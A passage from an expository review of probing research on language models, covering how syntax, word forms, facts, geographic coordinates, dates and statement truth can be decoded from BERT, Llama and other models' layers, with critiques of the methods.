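Individual sentences often broke the order. In a poster, Tenney and colleagues traced "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through BERT-base. By layer 2 or 3, the probes' predictions had settled on Toronto as the thing being smoked (that is, beaten). The predicted entity type changed from a place to an organisation, the sports team, only over layers 3 to 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the prediction for "today" changed from a common noun to part of a name in layers 3 to 5. Tenney and colleagues suggest that BERT used the semantic role to correct the entity type in the Toronto case. This is plausible,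 but the probes only show which prediction settled first.

### Objections to the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn replied in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation was inconclusive. According to Li and Subramani's summary, they argued that the pattern is more nuanced than depth alone explains. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), instead describe the core of the objection as doubt about whether the probe itself has learned the property.

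That doubt weakens comparisons between tasks, including the pipeline claim, much more than comparisons between layers, because a probe of the same design can learn about as much on its own at layer 3 as at layer 10. Tagging has a high baseline, many easy examples and few labels that depend on distant words, while coreference has none of these advantages. A task's average layer therefore reflects both how hard its examples are and what kind of information they require, and neither measure separates the two.

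*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which repeated the analysis on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, notes that the centre of gravity has another weakness, because its layer weights are learned in training and don't show which layers help on unseen data. But the paper also found that the weights mostly formed smooth curves when plotted by layer, although the probe has no information about which layers are neighbours. Random noise would be unlikely to produce such curves, so information probably appears and fades gradually from layer to layer.

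Liu and colleagues looked for the order without training a probe. For each token, they checked whether the direction of the other tokens' vectors predicts their length. They call a token a repelling magnet if the vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In five models, including BERT and Llama3.2-3B, the repelling magnets in early layers were overwhelmingly function words such as "the" and "was". The correlation was as high as 0.8 and declined in deeper layers.

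They also fine-tuned BERT for several tasks and replaced strong magnets with zeros. Removing early repelling magnets cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91 percent to below 10 percent but spared the tasks about meaning. Removing late attracting magnets did the reverse. This is the most direct support for the old order since the original paper, and Penn co-wrote both this study and the 2022 critique. But function words are the same in nearly every sentence, so a model can separate them from content words early without parsing the sentence. The removal results also come from copies of BERT fine-tuned for each task, which may have changed what their layers do.

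### Word forms in 25 models

Lexeme (a word's dictionary form) and inflection allow a cleaner comparison of layers because every word has both. A lexeme probe has to group "walk" with "walked", while an inflection probe has to group "walked" with "jumped". Li and Subramani ran both probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 models for English and smaller sets for Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

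The table shows the results of their linear probes for two of the models on English. Accuracy is in percent and selectivity is in points. The columns are relative layer depths.

| Model and property | Measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| | selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| BERT-base, lexeme | accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
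| | selectivity | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, inflection | accuracy | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| | selectivity | 4.1 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, lexeme | accuracy | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| | selectivity | −0.3 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 11.7 |

Linear probes can decode inflection at every layer, with selectivity mostly between 40 and 60 percentage points outside the earliest layers. Probe accuracy for lexemes falls with depth, steeply in BERT and gently in Llama. The steepest fall in English was in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 91.4 to 30.9 percent.

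Probes can already decode inflection with over 90 percent accuracy at the start, because endings such as "-ed" reveal most of it. The layers therefore add only about four to six points. Li and Subramani didn't separately examine words like "walk", which keep the same form in different grammatical functions and so would require context. Selectivity rises in BERT because accuracy on the random labels drops from 59 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the real labels hardly changes. The rise is another sign that word identity is getting harder to decode, not that inflection is getting clearer.

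Li and Subramani describe lexeme selectivity as near zero, but the values in their tables vary, reaching 18 points in English and 22 in Russian. The differences between languages make sense, because predicting lexemes is itself a control task in a language where every lexeme has only one form. The next table gives the number of forms per lexeme, calculated from the counts in each treebank, and the selectivity of a linear probe halfway through Qwen2.5-7B.

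| Language | Forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Selectivity rises with the number of forms in every language except Turkish, which has by far the smallest dataset. Low lexeme selectivity may therefore reflect the language and the control task more than the model.

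Li and Subramani's caveat about the number of classes is serious. The English data have 7,848 lexemes and 8 types of inflection, so there are about seven examples per lexeme and nearly 7,000 per inflection. Rare words cause many of the errors. Task difficulty could therefore explain part of the gap between lexeme and inflection. It can't fully explain the fall with depth, because the number of lexemes is the same at every layer, but any loss of clarity will affect a task with thousands of classes more.

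The fall doesn't always begin at the first layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe identified only 31.5 percent of Russian lexemes at the start, 96.0 percent a quarter of the way up and 69.6 percent at the end. The probe reads the last piece of each word, and in Russian that piece is often just an ending. The early layers presumably bring in information from the word's other pieces. (The paper's text also describes a fall in Turkish from 0.95 to 0.25 for linear probes, but no Turkish value in its table of linear results is below 0.53.)

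Li and Subramani suggest that lexical identity becomes less linearly encoded in deeper layers instead of disappearing. The BERT-base results seem to support this, since an MLP probe on the last layer identified 62.9 percent of lexemes and a linear probe identified 50.7 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the linear probe did better, identifying 74.9 percent to the MLP's 56.8. But the MLP had only 64 hidden units, a severe restriction when there are thousands of lexemes, so its lower score is weak evidence about whether the information is nonlinear.

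They also probed snapshots of two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, taken during training. Inflection was highly decodable from the earliest snapshots. Lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and then tended to decline, which fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that an untrained network preserves word identities better than a trained one.

Finally, Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection inside the model. They took the difference between the mean activations for two inflections, such as "-ing" and "-ed", and added it to individual words' activations. In most models, this flipped the inflection predicted by their linear probe 98 to 100 percent of the time. But moving an activation from the average of one class towards the average of another is almost bound to change the prediction of a linear classifier trained on those classes. The experiment shows that the classes lie in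 different directions but, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, not whether the model itself would write "jumping" instead of "jumped".

### Senses, phrases and changing situations

When Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo in 2018, they tested how well its layers distinguish word senses in context, without training any additional weights. They averaged the activations for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. The F1 score was 69.0 with ELMo's second layer and 67.4 with its first, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first sense in the dictionary. The second layer was better for word senses by 1.6 points, whereas the first was better for part-of-speech tags.

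In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict how concrete people judge a word to be in its sentence, and how strongly it relates to sight, hearing and nine other dimensions of sensation and action. Probes on Llama models did about as well as probes on BERT, even though a Llama activation can't contain information from later words. The researchers probed only the final layer, so the results don't show where in the model this information appears.

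Feng and colleagues also tested which tokens hold information about a word's meaning. In five-word sentences, they probed each word in turn for properties such as whether the subject or the object was animate. In the original Llama, probes failed badly on words that came before the subject or object being tested, because the model attends only to earlier words. Extra training with attention in both directions largely fixed this but made information about earlier words fade faster with distance. The choice of token can therefore matter as much as the choice of layer when probing for sentence-level meaning.

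Phrases like "moment to moment" have a meaning that the separate words don't supply. Gorzoni and colleagues probed four BERT-type models for the Italian equivalent of this pattern, using real examples and lookalikes. Probes on context-free vectors scored well above chance, and probes on activations beat them only in the middle and late layers. In an earlier study of English, Scivetti and Schneider also got their best scores in those layers, both for spotting the pattern and for telling its meanings apart.

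A text can also imply changes in a situation without stating the result. For example, if one beaker holds green liquid and another is empty, an instruction to pour the first into the second implies that the second now holds green liquid. Li, Nye and Andreas studied such cases in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), using instructions about beakers and transcripts of a text adventure game. A linear probe could predict many of the objects' current properties and relations from the activations of BART and T5, whose encoders can attend to the whole text.

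This is a stronger kind of result than finding a semantic role, because the label depends on combining several sentences. It also needs a stronger baseline. Most objects in a story don't change, so a baseline that always predicts no change will often be right, and a probe has to do better than that on the objects that did change. Othello-GPT's board is similar, with moves in place of sentences.

### Newer and larger models

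The original evidence for the pipeline came from BERT. According to Li and Subramani, a 2024 study of GPT-2 by Linyang He and others found syntactic structure in the first third of the layers, while word forms and features on the border between syntax and meaning were harder to decode. They also cite a 2025 study of Llama and OLMo by Cheng and others, which suggests that these models shift from surface features to abstract ones in earlier layers than older models do.

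In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 by comparing sentences instead of training probes. They paired about 2,000 sentences with paraphrases and with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of part-of-speech tags but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" has the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and the syntax twin "We can barely see the stars".

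The similarity score measures whether two sets of sentences have the same neighbours. If two originals have very similar vectors, their twins' vectors should also be close to each other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the sets are unrelated. When the vectors of the last few tokens were joined together, syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the central layers onward, until a clear drop at the last layer.

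To check what drives these scores, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same tag sequence. They then removed from each sentence's vector $x$ the part that points along this average $s$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

Removing the syntactic average substantially reduced syntactic similarity and also affected similarity of meaning. Removing the semantic average, taken over a sentence's translations into six languages, barely affected syntactic similarity. So the two kinds of information are partly but asymmetrically separable. Results on two much smaller models were qualitatively the same.

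The difference in the early layers comes partly from the test sentences themselves. Twins have the same word classes in the same order, and often the same function words, so they resemble each other before the model processes them. Paraphrases use different words and constructions, so they can only become similar once the layers have processed them. The experiment is good evidence that similarity of meaning peaks in the middle layers and that syntactic similarity persists throughout, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes syntax first.

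Middle layers are also useful outside linguistics. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and others, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that intermediate layers often gave better results than the final one. Researchers who probe only the last layer may therefore underestimate what a model represents. But a layer that is good for sorting texts by topic isn't necessarily where the model determines who did what to whom.

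The layer where probes are most accurate can differ even between models of the same size. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate idioms such as "bite the bullet" from ordinary sentences such as "the dog is outside". In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was highest in layers 12 to 16, at 97.5 percent. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input layer, at 85 percent, and fell close to chance by the end. There were only 40 sentences, so those peaks amount to 39 and 34 correct answers. An 85 percent score at the input layer, before the model has used any context, also suggests that the two groups differ in vocabulary, so the probes may have detected particular words rather than idiomatic meaning.

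### How much of the order survives

The strong version of the claim, that BERT finishes one step and passes the result to the next, has little support. In Tenney and colleagues' examples, BERT resolves steps out of order, and their probes did not test whether one step uses another's output. In newer models, probes can still detect syntax in the layers where meaning becomes easier to detect.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that on average, information tied to individual words is easiest to read in the early layers, while information that depends on wider context takes more layers. This may fully explain the apparent order of syntax and semantics. In edge probing, the two words on each side were nearly enough for the syntactic labels, while coreference and the finer semantic roles required more distant words. *Derivational Probing* found a similar pattern within syntax, with BERT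 forming short links inside phrases before the longer links to the main verb. A fair test would control for distance by comparing word senses that depend on the next word with verbs whose subjects are ten words away.

Even if properties reliably became decodable in the same order across layers, that order wouldn't show what a layer mostly contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe and tries to reconstruct a model's activations from known properties. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds in the top layers, yet those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. In Li and Subramani's data on text models, a single direction accounts for 90 percent of the variation in activations halfway through Pythia-6.9B, while it takes 2,051 directions to reach the same share in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet linear probes for English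 inflection score 97.4 percent at that depth in both models. Inflection scores can therefore stay flat while everything else the layers represent changes greatly, so probe scores alone don't justify calling a layer "syntactic" or "semantic".

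## What probes found about places, dates and relations between entities

A reader who knows English grammar can work out that "man" is a verb in "The old man the boats", but can't work out from grammar where Dante was born. If a probe predicts "Florence" from the activation for "Dante", the model may have stored that fact during its training. But the probe may also have relied on the form of the name, or learned the answer from its own training labels.

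### Filling in blanks

Researchers also use "probing" for behavioural tests, which grade a model's outputs without training a probe. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced one called LAMA, a benchmark of sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words and passes if the right one comes first. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, with one hand-written template for each of 41 relations.

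BERT-large got 32.3 percent of the Wikidata facts right, compared with 22.0 percent for always giving each relation's most common answer. It scored 74.5 percent on capital cities but only 24.3 percent on relations with several valid answers, such as which countries share a border. For about 60 percent of the facts, the right word was among its top ten predictions. A better wording of the prompt might bring the right word to the top, so Petroni and colleagues described LAMA scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains.

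BERT's accuracy drops sharply when researchers add negations or irrelevant statements to the prompts, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), for example, puts the word "Talk?" before a sentence about what birds can do.

But a model can also answer correctly by guessing, for instance that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome. On a version of LAMA without such helpful names, BERT-base scored 21.8 percent, below the 23.8 percent from always giving the most common answer.

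Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of each prompt template with learned vectors, which raised BERT-base's score on the full benchmark from 31.1 to 48.6 percent. The training and test facts didn't overlap, but a probe can still learn from the training facts how to guess the test facts. Zhong and colleagues showed this by training a simple classifier that saw only the words in each subject's name. It got 24.6 percent of all the facts right. It scored 59.6 percent on the relation "member of", apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA, and 62.0 percent on manufacturers, because the maker of the Chevrolet Impala, for example, is easy to guess. Trained prompts also got some facts right with a copy of BERT that had random weights and so had stored no facts.

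### Relations as linear maps

LAMA's facts also have a counterpart inside the model. When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the ___", it computes an activation $s$ for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and a final activation $o$, from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between are highly nonlinear. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) could replace them for all subjects of one relation:

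$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F(s_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i} s_i\right)$$

Here $F$ is the model's computation from $s$ to $o$. Its matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how $o$ changes when $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over $n = 8$ example subjects. The average underestimated the size of the change in $o$, so they multiplied it by a constant $\beta$, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

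This map is computed from the model's derivatives at eight examples. Its weights are not fitted to labels, as an ordinary probe's are, so it has little opportunity to learn facts from them. A linear regression fitted to the same number of examples matched the model's predictions less often than the map did.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the map's top word for a new subject matched the model's own, across 47 relations and using only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the map agreed with GPT-J on more than 60 percent of subjects. Agreement was about 93 percent for the superlatives of adjectives, 84 percent for capital cities and 44 percent for people's occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried exceeded 6 percent. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

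The map worked much less well on the starting vectors, so the early layers must add information about the subject. For the sport an athlete plays, it worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, possibly because later layers replace facts about the subject with information needed to predict the next word.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for relations between word forms, the map works nearly as well without $b$. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains linear maps on many more examples and tests them on subjects absent from the training set. The maps predict the vector that the model uses to score the answer as an output word, a target for which the 2023 study had found no linear encoding. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) was 0.69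 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. These maps beat a baseline that always gives the same answer. But a trained map could still get the answer from a word in a new subject's name, such as "football", so it also needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the name.

### When prompts and probes disagree

GPT-J can name dozens of chief executives when prompted, so it must have the information, but not in a form that a linear map can extract from the company's activation.

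Conversely, the linear map can recover a fact that the model fails to state when the prompt misleads it. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the right answer 2 percent of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject in the middle of the model, gave it 54 percent of the time.

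In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters who someone was married to, who made a product, which label released a recording and who wrote a work. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to judge from the activations whether an answer was correct. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative gain of 40 percent. The gain ranged from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

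For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues had to add that answer to the list of candidates. The result therefore shows that the model's activations can distinguish a right answer once it is in the input, which is easier than recalling it.

### Coordinates and dates from names

Places and dates allow a finer test than single-word answers because a prediction can be nearly right. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people, works and news events through Llama-2 and Pythia models, usually with no other text. They saved the activation of each name's last token at every layer and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations.

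The table gives the explained variance ($R^2$) of their linear probes at 60 percent of the model's depth. The last column shows how well Garg could predict the same targets from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-letter sequences. (The values for people and headlines follow from other figures that Garg reports.)

| Names | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
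| Places worldwide | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Places in the US | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Places in New York City | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. Pythia models scored much lower than Llama-2, perhaps because they were trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 2 trillion. MLP probes with 256 hidden units never beat linear probes by more than 0.02 and sometimes did worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the information is linearly decodable.

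Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference to the probes' scores, but putting ten random tokens before the place's name lowered them noticeably. The probes also mostly worked on kinds of place absent from their training data, so they don't need a separate direction for each kind.

Earlier models gave much weaker results. Liétard and colleagues probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the locations of 3,527 cities, using short sentences such as "He lives in X". The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, often close enough to identify the continent but little more.

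None of these models clearly beat Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. With an MLP probe, Word2Vec reduced the error by 67 percent relative to a control with shuffled coordinates, and BERT-large by 59 percent. With a linear probe, BERT-large reduced it by 56 percent and Word2Vec by 50 percent. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the older models were too small, which fits their own results, which improved steadily with model size.

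### Reading a map or learning one

Spelling explains part of these scores. About a quarter of the worldwide names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and names in the same language tend to share letter sequences. A spelling baseline, which is a classifier that sees only the name, can reveal this effect. Shuffling the coordinates can't, because it breaks the link between spelling and region along with everything else. For places worldwide and in the US, the Llama-2 probes explained 63 to 77 percent of the variance that spelling did not, so they use much more than the spelling of the name. In New York City, the 70B model's score was within the margin of error of the spelling baseline and the 7B model's was below it. Those probes may only be detecting borough names and street numbers.

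Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more serious worry themselves. Suppose that a model stores only which country each place is in, with a direction $v_c$ for each country $c$ such that $v_c \cdot h$ is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then compute

$$\text{latitude}(h) = \sum_c \text{lat}_c \,(v_c \cdot h)$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of the country's places in the training data. This is an ordinary linear probe. It would put every Norwegian town at the same latitude and get a high score, even though the model had stored only that the towns are Norwegian. The probe would have learned where Norway is from its labels.

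*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how accurate this shortcut could be on the same data. Predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the Llama-2-7B probe. For historical figures, knowing only the century gives an $R^2$ of almost exactly 1. A high score on either dataset is therefore no evidence of a detailed map or timeline. Within countries, the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude).

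Holding out entire countries tests more directly whether a probe relies on learned country positions, since it can't learn the position of a country missing from its training data. For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For Llama-2-70B, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was held out, compared with 0.5 for chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude, but conceded that features for larger regions could produce the same result.

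When Barenholtz held out entire continents, the probes on every kind of vector did worse than predicting the held-out places' average position. The two findings are compatible because a missing country has neighbours in the training data with a similar language or climate, so a probe can place it roughly between them, but a missing continent has far fewer such neighbours. Probes did a little better on dates. In a test that held out each fifth of the historical figures in turn, ordered by date of death, probes on Llama-2-7B still reached an $R^2$ of 0.19, while those on fixed word vectors scored below zero.

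Barenholtz also asked whether the scores require a language model. Wikipedia2Vec assigns one fixed vector to each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. Probes on these vectors reached 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. For year of death, the scores were 0.80 and 0.82. The comparison favours the fixed vectors somewhat, because they come from the same source as the datasets and already distinguish places that share a name. Even so, probes on the fixed vectors located places much less precisely, with a median error of about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2-7B.

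Barenholtz concludes that decodability alone can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. That is right, but a model that learns a fact through word associations has still stored that fact. The comparison undermines the claim that the model has a map more than the claim that it has information about where places are.

There is also some evidence that activations encode where places lie within countries. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe's $R^2$ was almost zero, but within countries its predictions correlated with true latitude at about 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the original probe. The original probe probably made little use of this information because only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in coordinates lies within countries, so using it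 would hardly have reduced the error.

### Evidence from newer models

Both of these challenges from 2026 use Llama-2, from 2023, and the older Pythia models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also uses Llama-2, fitting smooth curves and surfaces instead of straight directions to the 7B model's activations for US places and release dates.

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends coordinate probes to GPT, Qwen and Gemma models. MLP probes located places more accurately after the researchers tuned the models with explicit location information. Accuracy was often highest when that information was given as a continuous encoding rather than as written coordinates. The improvement is more evidence of what such tuning adds than of what a model learns from ordinary text.

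Tests of more recent models' outputs show a similar contrast between coarse and fine detail. *GPSBench* (2026) tested whether 14 models from 2025 could name places from their coordinates. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the correct country 96.5 percent of the time and the correct city 23.0 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, whose weights are public, scored 59.4 percent on countries and 1.0 percent on cities.

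## What probes found about the truth of statements

The probes for coordinates and dates predicted a fact about a name. A truth probe takes the activation for a whole statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and predicts whether the statement is true. Such a probe could help catch a model's false answers, especially when the model had the information to answer correctly. Early truth probes did well on simple statements, but later studies found that the scores depend heavily on how researchers make the false statements and what they compare the probe with.

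### Learning from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell built one of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they generated statements by filling templates with values from tables, and made false ones by substituting a random wrong value. "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" might become "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". The probe was an MLP with three hidden layers that took the last token's activation as input. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

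Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got very similar results. In the original study, the probe's average accuracy for Llama-2-7B was 83 percent at layer 16, halfway through the model, and 71 percent at the last layer. The best layer of OPT-6.7B, an older model, also gave 71 percent. The same kind of probe on BERT's activations scored 54 percent, and so did prompting the language model with a few labelled statements and asking it to label another. Accuracy varied a lot by topic. At layer 16 of Llama, it was 92 percent for cities but only 69 percent for chemical elements.

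Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. At layer 28, the AUROC was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64 percent. Accuracy rose to 71 percent with a threshold tuned on held-out data, so the probe's ranking transferred to the new statements better than its original threshold did.

### Learning without labels

Labels limit a truth probe to statements people can already check. Burns, Ye and colleagues avoided using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, it creates two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". It then standardises the activations of the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately, which removes the average difference between the two groups. Without this step,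 a probe could detect the word "yes" instead of whether the answer is true.

A linear probe followed by a sigmoid gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25.

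Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, this method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly, even though the probe was trained without labels. However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". If the probabilities in each pair add up to 1, replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the researcher has to decide.

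In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled statements but used a much simpler probe, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Their statements were short and unambiguous, and the resulting directions transferred across topics and sentence structures. This probe can hardly memorise individual statements, so its success on new topics was better evidence of a shared truth direction than an MLP's success.

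### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann challenged these results in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did not generalise to negated versions of the statements. A probe that detects truth should recognise that "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true. They also argued that a probe may track something that merely accompanies truth in its training data. The unsupervised method has this weakness too, because any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair can bring its loss to zero. One such property is whether most people would agree with a statement, which differs from truth only where most people are wrong.

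*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that the failure on negations depends on the layer. The main experiments trained a linear probe on each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes in the middle layers handled negated statements well.

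A model of truth representations that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 helps to explain the reversal. It writes an activation as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while $t_P$ switches sides when the sentence contains "not". A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, then, apart from a constant, it gives a statement the score

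$$\tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + s\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

For negated statements, $s$ is −1, so the ranking reverses whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was declining.

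The product $\tau s$ has a simple meaning for these sentences:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

The early layers therefore probably represent whether the city is associated with the country, and later layers combine this with "not". *Testing the Limits* describes the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. But polarity alone can't produce a reversed ranking here, because every statement in the negated test set contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's objection is right about the early layers, where the probe detects an association that coincides with truth in its training data. It is weaker for the middle layers, where probes trained only on affirmative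 statements still transfer to negated ones.

### Counting, arithmetic and the wording of the prompt

Probes trained on simple facts also transferred to statements that joined two facts with "and". They failed when a statement required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Munich, Dortmund". On lists of five cities, a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two had 0.57. The drop began with lists of three. A list of two may be easier because the model can check whether both cities match instead of counting.

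Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes detected whether "37 + 15 = 52" was correct, but only in later layers than for facts about cities, and they transferred poorly to sums with more steps. Even a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. These failures may be weak evidence about truth directions. If a model can't work out a sum, a probe can't tell from its activations whether the proposed answer is right, and the study didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers.

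Probe results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the added wording. It also improved some transfer. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without the added wording, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The question without "Answer:" barely changed the directions, and a meaningless sentence followed by "Answer:" did not improve transfer. After "Answer:", the model's next word is likely to be its verdict, so the probe may partly be detecting an upcoming "yes" or "no".

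Background text changes truth directions too. Adarsh and colleagues compared the directions for the same statements with and without a relevant passage, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the early layers and moved closer together in the middle ones, but never coincided. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. A truth probe trained on statements without passages may therefore need retraining for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

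### More plausible falsehoods

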